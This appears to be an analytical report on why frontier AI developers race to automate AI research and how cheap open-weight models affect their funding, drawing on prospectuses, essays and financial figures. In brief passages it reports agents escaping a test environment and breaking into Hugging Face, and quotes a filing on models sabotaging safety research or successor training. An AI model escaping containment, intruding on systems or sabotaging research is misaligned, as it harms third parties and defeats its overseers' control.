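METR has published no comparable assessment of Moonshot or Z.ai, so open developers may be accelerating too. None of these studies measures how much a laboratory gains from downloading a model instead of building one. METR's own tests of public models help only partly, because the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Giving K3 the same tasks as OpenAI's agents, with the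 same tools and budget, would produce a first direct estimate of the lag in research automation. But those tasks come from OpenAI's private work, and the company has little reason to give them to a competitor.

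## What developers say they are racing for

AI companies have explained why they want research to move faster in essays, mission statements and, in a few cases, share prospectuses. Investors can sue over a false statement in a prospectus, but a private company risks little by exaggerating its mission in a blog post. A company may also give one reason to investors and another to officials.

### OpenAI's three goals

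On 8 June 2026, OpenAI published *Built for broad benefit*, a plan for the general public by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman and Pachocki (2026) name three goals: to build an automated AI researcher, to speed up economic growth while sharing the gains widely, and to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI".

OpenAI has a loose target date of March 2028 for its AI researcher. Altman and Pachocki write that by then the company "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems working with its staff, but they don't say how large a fraction. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since announced that it reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern".

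The plan's main argument for the automated researcher is about safety. Altman and Pachocki expect AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. They think people will need such systems to make enough progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI to act as its developers intend. This is a reason to want an automated researcher but not to have one first, because a company that cared only about alignment could use a rival's system if the rival sold it. Altman and Pachocki come closest to explaining the hurry when they call the incentives of "commercial and national competition" hard to escape, but they don't say which kind of competition affects OpenAI more.

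Cheap open models would affect the three goals differently. Another developer's free model could help give everyone a personal AGI and speed up the economy, and the plan lists affordability and open ecosystems among the things that matter. Taken literally, the plan gives OpenAI some reason to welcome Kimi K3. But OpenAI has to pay for its research, and a free model also takes paying customers. K3 does less for the goal of automating research, since OpenAI already has better models for that.

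Altman and Pachocki also reject the most extreme strategic prize, writing that a future in which a few institutions control most of the capability and benefits can't be a good one. But if a lead in automated research lasts, the winner could gain that control even without intending to. They propose an international organization that could coordinate the leading AI projects and slow them down when necessary. Until one exists, OpenAI has no reason under their plan to let a rival automate research first.

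### Anthropic's reasons, before and after it sought investors

Anthropic described the same goal publicly in June. *When AI builds itself* traces how the company's staff went from writing all their own code to delegating hours of work to AI agents, and calls the possible next stage, recursive self-improvement, "closing the loop". Anthropic says its work is heading in this direction, but that recursive self-improvement is "not inevitable" and could make losing control of AI more likely.

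Anthropic also said it would support a pause in development, provided that several well-funded laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, stopped on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). This condition amounts to an admission that Anthropic is racing, but it doesn't show what the company fears losing to its rivals.

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must submit before first selling shares to the public, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. After reading it closely, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that closing the loop is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

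That is Mowshowitz's summary, not a quotation, and he has long worried about the dangers of such a plan. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the filing only on what might go wrong. In those passages, Anthropic says that its models write a growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", so a model with the wrong aims could sabotage that work or the training of its successors. Anthropic thus describes itself as already depending on automated research.

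If Mowshowitz's summary is right, Anthropic's prospectus supports the single-prize hypothesis better than any other developer's statement. Anthropic would need to automate research to keep its customers, and it would need their money to pay for more research. But one would expect a prospectus to include this argument whatever Anthropic's motives were, because a company can hardly ask investors for billions of dollars to reach a capability first without explaining how that will make money.

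A week later, Anthropic added to the risk factors. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), the company said in the amended filing that it had no plans to let Claude design and develop frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if this became technically possible. Anthropic was considering a change to its safety policy to keep people in control of the process. Agents could still run nearly every experiment while a few people approved the results, and the company would gain most of the speed. But if human approval became the slowest step, a rival that skipped it would have an advantage, making it harder for Anthropic to maintain this position.

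### Amodei on open-weight models

Dario Amodei gave a different account of what is at stake in late July, a few days after K3 launched, in a statement on Anthropic's website written mainly for officials and other companies. Many technology companies had signed an open letter defending open weights, and some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on Chinese models to protect its sales. Amodei said that the company had never asked for such a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

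Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States has. It could then gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people more thoroughly than any government has before. He names the Chinese Communist Party as the most capable threat, though not the only one. He writes that it is "irrelevant" to this fear whether such a government's models are open or whether American businesses use them. The most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services.

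Amodei worries less, but still seriously, about people using powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and about models that do not behave as their developers intended. Openness does matter for these risks, because developers can't easily add safeguards to an open-weight model or monitor its use, and can't withdraw it after release. But he points out that the people who would misuse a model are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so banning those businesses from using it would not reduce the risk.

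He gives his reasons for the three measures he wants instead of a ban:

- **Chips.** The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling. Amodei argues that China makes too few chips of its own to build better models than the American ones.
- **Distillation.** The government should act against distillation on an industrial scale. In Amodei's view, it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but can't take them past it.
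- **Testing.** Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should go through compulsory safety tests before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The tests would have to be global to work, and Amodei thinks China might agree because it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

Amodei agreed with the open letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition for at least some uses. He disputed its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. He wanted tests to decide such questions.

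If Amodei means what he says, K3 should have changed little about why Anthropic races. He fears that an authoritarian state will win the strategic prize, and that state's best model is dangerous whether or not Americans can download it. But this argument applies only to models built under an authoritarian government. If an American developer published its best weights, China's army could use them too, so openness would matter a great deal.

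The statement is less convincing as an explanation of how fast Anthropic moves. Amodei says that China can't overtake the United States without American chips. If so, keeping those chips from China would protect the American lead even if Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down, whichever of them was ahead. Fear of China might explain why an American company wants the United States to stay ahead, but not why two American companies race each other, unless each thinks the other would misuse the lead or that the chip controls will fail.

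His view of distillation also fits awkwardly with Anthropic's business, because every model the company sells gives Chinese developers more to copy. Anthropic may have no choice, since it needs revenue to stay at the frontier, but it is accepting some strategic risk for commercial gain.

### Companies that earn their money elsewhere

The stated aims of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, are the purest version of the arrival hypothesis. When it launched in June 2024, the company announced "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence, and promised to protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. The founders were addressing possible recruits as much as anyone. With nothing on sale, the company can't lose customers to a free model, but it could still lose investors, who will want to know how a superintelligence would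 make money if someone else gave away a similar one soon afterwards.

In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Mark Zuckerberg wrote that publishing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue because selling access to models was not its business. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system. In *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), he set a goal of giving everyone a superintelligence for their own purposes, reported early signs that Meta's systems were improving themselves, and said the company would have to be careful about what it released openly. Meta's main business was still advertising, so a new need to sell models can't explain the change. Zuckerberg gave safety as the reason, but by the time Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark in 2026, the model may also have seemed too valuable to share.

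Google DeepMind and xAI say little about rivals or money in their stated aims. Google DeepMind's mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, which is broad enough to allow almost anything. Its 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* discusses the possibility that AI will speed up AI research in a self-reinforcing loop as something to prepare for rather than as a goal. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, announced in 2023 that its aim was to understand the universe.

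At Alibaba's cloud conference in September 2025, chief executive Eddie Wu told customers and investors that AGI was certain to arrive and was only the beginning. He said the goal was superintelligence, which AI would reach in a final stage by improving itself. In the same speech he compared Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, to Android, the free phone software that earns Google money indirectly. Alibaba rents out computing power, so a popular free model can bring it customers, and giving models away is consistent with its stated goal of superintelligence.

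Moonshot AI's slogan is about finding the best way to turn energy into intelligence. Z.ai, which went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, told investors that it was pursuing AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described open release as a matter of culture more than commerce. All three companies publish their best models, and none of these aims depends on keeping the best model scarce.

| Developer | Main audience | Stated aim | What a rival's free model would change |
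|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2026) | Public | Automated researcher, economic growth, personal AGI for all | Advances the last two aims but takes revenue |
| Anthropic (2026) | Investors, with prospectus liability | Responsible development of advanced AI, with automated research central to the business | Lowers prices; puts more weight on the research lead |
| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | Recruits and investors | Superintelligence as the only product | No sales to lose, but funding may be harder to find |
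| Meta (2025) | Public | Personal superintelligence | Little direct loss of revenue |
| Alibaba (2025) | Cloud customers and investors | Superintelligence, with Qwen as a common platform | More cloud demand, but less of it through Qwen |
| Z.ai (2026) | Investors, with prospectus liability | AGI | Competes directly with its own open models |

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers that most need to sell models, talk about superintelligence, but Zuckerberg and Wu have set the same goal for companies with large incomes from other businesses. This is only weak evidence that developers don't talk about superintelligence just to sell access to models, because a listed company can raise its share price with an ambitious AI strategy even if it gives the models away.

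### Is superintelligence an excuse to stop competing?

The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow thinks the companies' warnings have a commercial purpose. His argument in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products* (2026) starts with how easily customers can leave. He writes that scores of OpenAI's best customers switched to Claude almost overnight after one major update. At a trade show in Las Vegas, he asked every maker of AI gadgets what they would do if their supplier raised its prices, and all of them said they could change to another chatbot with a click.

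AI companies hope to spend heavily on a model and then earn the money back, as a railway does once it has laid its tracks. But Doctorow argues that a rival will always build a better model, so the spending never ends. The companies could escape by agreeing to stop competing, but that would break antitrust law, and Chinese open-weight models that are only four months behind would take their customers. The companies therefore need a story that would persuade the government to permit the agreement and protect them from China, and Doctorow thinks fear of superintelligence could be that story.

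Doctorow says that AI companies lose money on every new customer, but Parekh (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”* that Anthropic's prospectus showed an operating profit for the second quarter. Doctorow's account of the race doesn't depend on those losses, because profitable companies can also be stuck in a race they would like to leave. If customers can switch immediately, a company that pauses will lose sales whether or not anybody builds a superintelligence. Developers who complain that competition forces them to hurry may therefore just be describing an ordinary market.

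Amodei opposes a ban on Chinese models, which a company that wanted protection from China should have welcomed. His position is therefore less self-serving than Doctorow's theory predicts. But Anthropic would still benefit overall if the government adopted his position, because the limits he wants on chips and distillation would also protect it, and a large company can afford compulsory tests more easily than a smaller competitor just above the threshold.

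Doctorow's explanation also fits poorly with warnings that embarrass the companies. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving because Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and neither was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Their sincerity makes it hard to believe that the companies invented the fear for commercial reasons, though it doesn't prove that executives share their motives.

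Executives' statements are harder to judge. Pachocki of OpenAI wrote on 6 September that racing ahead "at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes, and that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier. It had also given up some speed by pausing parts of its frontier development, but only after an accident in which its agents escaped their test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Curi and colleagues quote the New York legislator Alex Bores, who says that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. A company's lobbying is better evidence of its aims than an essay, because the company pays for the lobbying and expects to live with the result.

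A company can also want to slow down both because it believes superintelligence is dangerous and because an agreement with its rivals would be good for profits. Doctorow gives a reason to look carefully at who would benefit from a particular rule, but he does not show that the danger is imaginary or that nobody wants to reach superintelligence first.

### Warnings with legal consequences

A prospectus ought to be more reliable than an essay, because American law lets people who buy the shares sue if it contains a material falsehood or leaves out something important. The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, argues that for five years Anthropic could discuss existential risk with few consequences for itself, and that the warnings even helped the company by setting it apart as the cautious laboratory. In a prospectus, the same warnings are legal representations to potential investors.

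The law does less to discourage companies from exaggerating risks, though. A company is more likely to be sued for leaving out a danger that later hurts shareholders than for listing one that never arrives, so lawyers have a reason to list everything. Anthropic's risk factors fill 94 pages, in which Nolan found a warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and an acknowledgement that people inside the company share the concern. These passages are good evidence that Anthropic takes the possibility seriously enough to disclose it, but much weaker evidence of whether the company is racing to build such AI first.

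Some of the warnings also serve as advertising. 凤凰网 notes that sceptics point out that a prospectus is partly promotional, and that a company that says its AI may soon speed up its own development is also promising investors rapid growth. The warnings did not put buyers off. Ingram (2026) reports in *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* that Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, before trading began on 19 November.

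Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic tried to sound as much like a normal company as it could in its prospectus, mentioning existential risk only briefly and playing down both the danger and its willingness to give up money for safety. If he is right, the prospectus understates any aims that would worry shareholders, including any desire to be first at the expense of profit.

The most believable passage is Anthropic's admission, in the amended filing, that it had been slow to notice a large speed-up in its research and that this could happen again. The admission neither promotes the company nor looks like a standard precaution, and a company that sells itself as careful has no obvious reason to invent it. This makes it more likely that the speed-up is real, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic wanted it.

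The prospectus also describes legal arrangements that matter more than its language about missions. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". One share held by the co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. Outside shareholders therefore can't force Anthropic to put profit first. These arrangements would allow Anthropic to pursue safety, or to try to be first to automate research, even if sales suffered, but they don't show which of these the founders would choose.

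Parekh reports that OpenAI is likely to sell shares to the public next year. In its June plan, OpenAI justified an automated researcher mainly by the needs of alignment. If its prospectus justifies the same system by the need to keep up with competitors, that will be some evidence that the reasons OpenAI gives depend on its audience.

### Limits that rivals would share

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed slowing the race by having laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A laboratory would have to show it had adequate safeguards before going past each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

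The agreement would need a measure of ability, and Pachocki suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct tokens in a passage the probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>N</sub>, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p<sub>1</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>)/N).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If the probability rises to one in eight, perplexity falls to 8. Perplexity is attractive as a measure because it is a single number that improves smoothly as models get better at prediction, and a laboratory can calculate it without designing new tasks.

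Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure leaves out much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. This can make a model much better at writing software or running experiments without improving its ability to predict ordinary text. A laboratory could therefore stay under the limit while improving the skills that matter most for automated research.

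If the limits worked, they would remove some of the reward for being first, because a laboratory that reached a limit early would have to wait and others could catch up. This resembles the common rule in Gan's model, under which developers slow down because nobody gains or loses ground by doing so. But the companies would still compete to reach each limit and to be first to prove that their safeguards were good enough. A laboratory that expected to prove this first could support the agreement and still want to lead. One that feared it was falling behind might also support it, since the agreement would hold back the leader.

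The limits would be costly for a company that cares only about sales, unless they also applied to developers of open models. Suppose the American laboratories stopped at a limit for a year and open models reached it after four months. For the next eight months, customers could download free models as capable as any the laboratories sold. The laboratories could still compete on cost, reliability and service, but they could no longer charge more for a better model. A company focused on sales should therefore reject the proposal or insist that Chinese developers join, and Doctorow would expect it to insist. Amodei also wants China to take part in safety testing, though the reason he gives is that testing in only some countries would leave dangerous models on the market.

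Altman and Brockman compared building superintelligence unsafely with never building it, and preferred to keep human control. They did not say what OpenAI would do if it could stop but expected a competitor to continue, which is the choice that drives a race. Anthropic has been clearer about this choice. In June it made a pause conditional on others stopping too, and Mowshowitz found the same position in the prospectus, where Anthropic commits to having outside evaluators work inside the company but leaves slowing down to the industry as a whole.

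## Company accounts: how customer revenue pays for frontier research

A laboratory that wants to automate research before its rivals do still has to pay for chips and staff, even if it doesn't care about sales for their own sake. Part of the money comes from customers. Most of the rest comes from shareholders, lenders and cloud companies, who provide it because they expect large sales later. Cheap open models could therefore slow a strategic race by cutting laboratories' funding, even if being first remains just as valuable.

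A simple formula combines the two sources:

research budget = margin × sales + outside money.

The margin here is the share of sales left after a company pays for serving its customers and for its other running costs. The table uses invented figures for a company that sells $50 billion of AI a year and starts with a 50% margin and $40 billion from investors.

| Illustrative case | From customers | From investors | Research budget |
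|---|---|---|---|
| 50% margin | $25 billion | $40 billion | $65 billion |
| Open models cut the margin to 20% | $10 billion | $40 billion | $50 billion |
| Investors also halve their money | $10 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion |

Investors frightened by price competition take away $20 billion here, more than the $15 billion lost to lower margins.

The example also favors the company by assuming that its sales stay at $50 billion after its prices fall. Serving customers costs $25 billion at the start and $40 billion at a 20% margin, so if the cost per request is unchanged, the number of requests must rise by 60%. If the number of requests stayed the same, sales would fall to about $31 billion and contribute only about $6 billion to research. To contribute $25 billion again at the lower margin, the company would need $125 billion in sales and four times as many requests as at the start.

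### Anthropic's customers

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November, so outsiders can check how much of its research is funded by customers. Customer revenue covered all of it in the first half of 2026. Revenue was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, and *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used. The surplus slightly overstates how well revenue covers costs, because Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, which uses no cash.

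Customers paid far more than it cost to serve them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of their tokens at $2.4 billion over the six months, which left almost $14 billion for everything else, including the much larger computing bill for research. Some of that $14 billion never reached Anthropic, because it counts as revenue the full value of sales that cloud companies make for it, including the share those companies keep.

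Anthropic still has most of the money its investors put in. Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand, so on his figures it had used only about $10 billion of outside money. Tully gives a lower figure of $122 billion for cash and short-term investments. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives a higher one of $146.6 billion at the end of September, but this includes a credit line. The company's net loss of about $81 billion for the first half used little of this cash. It came mostly from an accounting rule about notes that convert into shares, which became more valuable as Anthropic did.

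In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue reached $17.0 billion, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company as attributing the loss to $5.0 billion spent on compute under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and a $2.0 billion charge for matching its employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its need to rent extra chips at short notice suggests that customers were not leaving for Kimi K3.

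Price competition had a small visible effect on the accounts. Nolan found that contract discounts and price cuts on new model versions took about $600 million off revenue between the second quarter and the third, and that revenue would otherwise have been 3% to 4% higher. This figure leaves out customers who went elsewhere, and it can't include price rises that Anthropic would have liked to make but didn't.

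Growth slowed as well, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz blames several unpopular versions of Opus, data retention problems with Fable, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra, rather than open models such as K3, which came out early in the third quarter. If he is right, Anthropic's most damaging competitor that summer was Astra, another expensive closed model.

### OpenAI's investors

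OpenAI is private, so its figures come from people journalists have spoken to and documents they have seen. Dina (2026) gathers most of these figures in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The adjusted results in the table exclude share-based pay and, for Anthropic, the donations.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
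| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | Almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | Profit of about $2.5 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion |
| Operating result | Loss of $0.6 billion | Loss of about $13.5 billion |

The two revenue figures are not quite comparable, because OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales through partners, but no accounting rule could explain the difference in results. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) puts OpenAI's loss at $1.09 per dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 the quarter before. Revenue rose by $3.3 billion between the two quarters, but the adjusted loss grew by $0.8 billion, so costs must have risen by about $4.1 billion.

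OpenAI therefore depends much more than Anthropic does on investors who expect it to make money later, and in the autumn there were signs that some of them had doubts. At the end of September its annualized revenue, a full year's sales projected from recent subscriptions and usage, was about $50 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, had already corrected a much higher figure. By the end of November annualized revenue was still about $50 billion, 20% less than the company had hoped for, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Landymore also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target.

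This is the best evidence so far that weak sales deter investors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported that OpenAI had completed the first $11 billion of a round that valued it at $1.25 trillion. That $11 billion equals about three months of adjusted losses at the third quarter's rate, although, as 金融界 notes, an operating loss is not the same as cash spent.

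Open models may have had little to do with it, though. Landymore blames the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2 and customers who did not increase their spending. Investors could also put their money into Anthropic, whose share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Nearly all the shares on offer came from Anthropic rather than existing shareholders, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so nearly all the proceeds were available for chips and research. Four months after K3, investors were still willing to fund an expensive closed laboratory, though they had become more selective about which one.

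### The price cuts of summer 2026

In the summer OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, and Anthropic abandoned a plan to raise the price of Sonnet 5. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) treats these decisions as a response to Chinese developers. Z.ai charged $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, compared with $10 for Sonnet 5. Liu interviewed an entrepreneur in Los Angeles who had installed GLM-5.2 on his own server and found it as good as Claude for about 70% of his daily work.

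Large customers were already complaining about their bills before K3. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quoted a technology executive who called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". It also cited a consultant who said a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month.

But the closed laboratories were also undercutting each other. The Decoder's *OpenAI vs. Anthropic* reports that OpenAI was considering price cuts to win customers from Anthropic and expected Anthropic to do the same. OpenAI might well have cut its prices without any Chinese competition, though perhaps by less than 80%.

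A lower price doesn't have to mean a lower margin, either. Suppose Luna had earned a 50% margin before the cut. At a fifth of the old price, OpenAI would lose money on every request unless the cost of running the model had fallen by at least 60%. If the cost had fallen by 80%, the margin would still be 50%. OpenAI said running costs had come down, but outsiders can't tell whether the cut reduced the money available for research without knowing by how much those costs fell. With the same starting margin and no change in running costs, the 20% cut to Terra's price would leave a margin of 37.5%.

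The cuts seem to have helped sales. The Straits Times credits them, along with new models and a push into AI agents, for OpenAI's recovery in the third quarter. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that its business with companies had doubled in those three months and now brought in more than half its revenue. However, the growth had stopped by November.

Liu's figures from OpenRouter also suggest that Chinese developers have gained a larger share of usage than of spending. In August, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter were Chinese. Yet Chinese models had the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories, and American models led in most of the others. Switching models is unusually easy on OpenRouter, so the average corporate customer has probably shifted less to Chinese models than OpenRouter's users have.

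### Can a frontier laboratory keep its margin?

Vox argued in July 2026 that frontier AI may become a low-margin business. FXEmpire's *Could Open Source AI Challenge the Valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic?* raises the same concern for investors, asking whether the leaders' advantage can survive falling prices and credible alternatives. But Thompson, also writing in July 2026, thinks the leading laboratories will be fine.

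His argument depends on research being a fixed cost, which a company pays once however much it sells, while the cost of serving customers rises with every request. If the tokens behind each dollar of revenue cost 50 cents to produce, a company with $100,000 of revenue spends $50,000 on them, and one with $100 million spends $50 million. Downloading K3 saves a company the cost of research but not the cost of serving customers, so a free model can't push prices close to zero. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, half of what OpenAI charges for Sol, but K3 is only slightly cheaper per task, probably because it uses more tokens.

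Thompson argues persuasively that free models still cost money to use. But this doesn't show that the laboratories can keep paying for frontier research, because a company serving K3 doesn't have to recover research costs. Suppose several such companies can each produce an answer for 50 cents, and they compete until they charge little more than that. If OpenAI can produce an equally good answer for 40 cents, it can also charge 50 cents and have 10 cents left for research. It is still in business, and even beating its competitors, but its margin is 20%, as in the second row of the example at the start. To raise that margin, it needs either a larger cost advantage or a model whose answers are worth more.

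22V Research (2026), which advises investors, gives a reason to expect margins to rise even as prices fall. It estimates that Anthropic would earn $45 billion a year if its data centres drew an average of 2 gigawatts, ran at 60% of capacity, and sold half their output to customers at $1.75 per million tokens. If the price fell to $1, Anthropic would need 75% more tokens from the same electricity to earn as much. New generations of chips could provide that increase, but a company serving K3 can buy them too, and competition would then pass much of the saving on to customers. Anthropic would keep the saving only if it had better access to chips or used them more efficiently.

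Some of today's low prices may not last. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the cheapest suppliers charge less than it costs to serve their customers, and that private lenders cover the difference. If the lenders stopped, the cheapest prices would have to rise, which would relieve some of the pressure on Anthropic's margin. But Anthropic and OpenAI also need lenders, so a pullback in lending could hurt them too.

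### Spending next year's revenue

Anthropic has to order chips and data centres years before it knows how much revenue they will produce. If it orders too little, customers go to its competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not be able to pay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) recounts that Dario Amodei described this problem at a conference in December 2025 and said Anthropic therefore planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thought possible.

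Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion of compute commitments in Anthropic's October prospectus. The amendment of 2 November put total commitments at $895.4 billion, mostly for computing, and the amendment of 10 November put them at $900.9 billion. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months to September 2027, about as much as Anthropic would earn in a year at the third quarter's rate. Payments then average about $117 billion a year through the end of 2030.

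Tully examined seven Anthropic infrastructure deals worth $630 billion and found that the company could not cancel 70% of them by value. According to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, but only as they deliver the capacity, whether or not Anthropic uses it. The SpaceX contract costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to Inter Capital's *Meet the Father of Claude*.

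Anthropic's customers have made much smaller commitments. Many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, and in June the company had only about $10.8 billion of signed business still to deliver. Kahn quotes Anthropic's warning that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its own commitments. So far, existing customers have increased their spending. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% in September, which means they were spending around nine times as much as a year before.

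Because of these contracts, a loss of revenue would affect research more slowly than the formula suggests. If every customer left tomorrow, Anthropic would have around $200 billion, including the proceeds of the share sale. That would pay for about two years of the compute it has ordered, ignoring wages and all other costs. Anthropic could use the chips that no longer served customers for research, so a sudden loss of customers could speed up its research before slowing it down. Few boards would spend their last $200 billion that way, but the founders control most of the votes, and a company that cared only about winning the AI race might be tempted.

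Expected sales affect how much Anthropic can raise from investors, even before the revenue arrives. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports an estimate by Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, that the company's value could fall from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if it spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and revenue did not keep up. The $150 billion difference is more than Anthropic had raised in total before the share sale. At the lower value, each new share would bring in about a tenth less.

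Cloud companies also invest in AI developers based on expected future sales, including sales of their own cloud services to those developers. In April, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, with $5 billion paid immediately and up to $20 billion when Anthropic reached certain milestones. Anthropic agreed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. If Anthropic's customers keep buying, Amazon gets back several times what it invested, but if they don't, Amazon's own investment will have funded Anthropic's spending on its cloud.

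Lenders take a similar risk indirectly. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a deal of roughly $36 billion, still unconfirmed in June, in which a specially created company would borrow money, buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. The lenders would depend on Anthropic's rent and, if the rent stopped, on the resale value of the chips. Broadcom, which helps to design the chips, would support that value for the safest part of the debt. Free models would not necessarily ruin these lenders, since a company serving K3 might lease the chips instead, though probably at a lower rent.

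The Bank of England was worried about this kind of arrangement in late November. In its Financial Stability Report, it called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was becoming more likely to spread to others. The Bank also thought share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected. Reuters reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026.

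The Bank's warning was about banks and markets, but it also applies to the race to automate research, because the same lenders and cloud companies finance several developers. If cheap open models made one laboratory miss its payments, its rivals might find it harder to borrow the following month, even if their own sales were fine. In the example at the start, that would move the whole industry from the second row to the third.

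None of this has yet reduced spending. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill in the third quarter was 382% higher than a year earlier, and the company kept adding to its commitments after K3. This is some evidence against the view that a good open model will quickly lead developers to spend less on the frontier. But we can't infer from it why they spend, since a company that couldn't meet customer demand would also order chips.

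### Developers with other sources of money

Google and Meta don't need to sell AI models to pay for research. Their annual reports for 2024 show net profits of about $100 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet, and $62 billion for Meta, mostly from advertising. Suppose a company had a research budget of $65 billion, with $60 billion coming from advertising and $5 billion from model sales of $10 billion at a 50% margin. If open models cut that margin to 20%, its budget would fall by only $3 billion, compared with $15 billion for the company in the first example.

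Google is less insulated than this suggests, because it rents data centres to Anthropic. If Anthropic's customers left, Google would eventually have to find other tenants for $121.3 billion of computing, though companies serving open models might take much of it. Meta has no such customer to lose, but its shareholders can ask why it spends so much on models that bring in little money directly. Its advertising profits let it keep spending, and shareholders would struggle to stop it because Mark Zuckerberg controls the votes.

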